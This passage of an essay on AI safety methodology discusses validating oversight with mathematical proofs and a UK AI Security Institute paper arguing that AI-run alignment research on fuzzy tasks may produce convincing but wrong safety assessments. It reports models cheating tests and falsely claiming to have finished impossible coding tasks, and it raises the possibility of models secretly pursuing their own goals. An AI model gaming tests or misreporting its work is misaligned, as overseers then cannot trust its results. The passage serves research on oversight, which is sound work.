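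There should be enough wrong proofs for the experiment. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that five AI systems each passed between zero and nine of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026. Wrong solutions could receive negative scores, because reading them takes referees' time. The experiment would also help mathematicians now. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt warns that their institutions are not adapting to what is coming, which may include many subtly wrong proofs.

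### Tasks without clear criteria

Good results in mathematics might be only weak evidence that overseers can judge whether an AI system is honest or safe. A proof is wrong if one necessary step is wrong, and experts nearly always agree on the error once someone points to it. Checking a single step can't settle whether a system is safe or honest, because safety depends on how the system will behave in situations nobody has seen, and honesty depends on what it believes as well as what it says.

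Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute develop this concern in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where researchers can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically wrong, so errors go undetected.

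Bowkis and colleagues' main example is a plan to have AI agents do alignment research. The agents and their human colleagues would have to estimate how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. Nobody can measure this directly, so they would rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how relevant the results are. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Most sciences correct such errors by trying things and seeing what happens, but in alignment the error might come to light only after developers have deployed a dangerous system.

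AI-generated errors will probably be harder to catch than human ones, because training selects for work that looks right to reviewers, the mistakes may not resemble human mistakes, and some arguments may be too difficult for people to follow. Agents that share training data and weights may also make the same errors, so several of their studies provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies.

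Many weak-to-strong studies assume that a small model's labels are enough like a person's, so they could all be misleading for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million times. If all ten instead depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, the chance that they are all misleading is 20 percent.

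The paper makes a good case that such failures are possible, but it does not estimate how common they are. It cites results from current models on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These cases are evidence that models produce misleading work, but not that such work usually escapes notice, because researchers caught them.

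The argument also applies to the grades given above. Judging whether a proxy result will carry over to superhuman AI is itself a fuzzy task with no feedback, and the people judging may share the same blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues also face a version of the extrapolator's circle. They think the way out is either a theory that reliably predicts generalisation or a better way to judge the real task.

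In the meantime, they suggest practising on fuzzy tasks with known answers. One kind is easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else, as in sandwiching. Another uses research whose results appeared after the model's training cutoff. For example, people and small models could read the early evidence for a disputed scientific finding and predict whether it held up.

Adding a task like this to the validation design would show whether proxies that predict human judgment in mathematics also predict it where the criteria are less clear. The task would still favour questions that somebody eventually settled. If small models matched people's mistakes on proofs but not on disputed findings, researchers would have a reason not to extend the mathematical results to judgments of safety.
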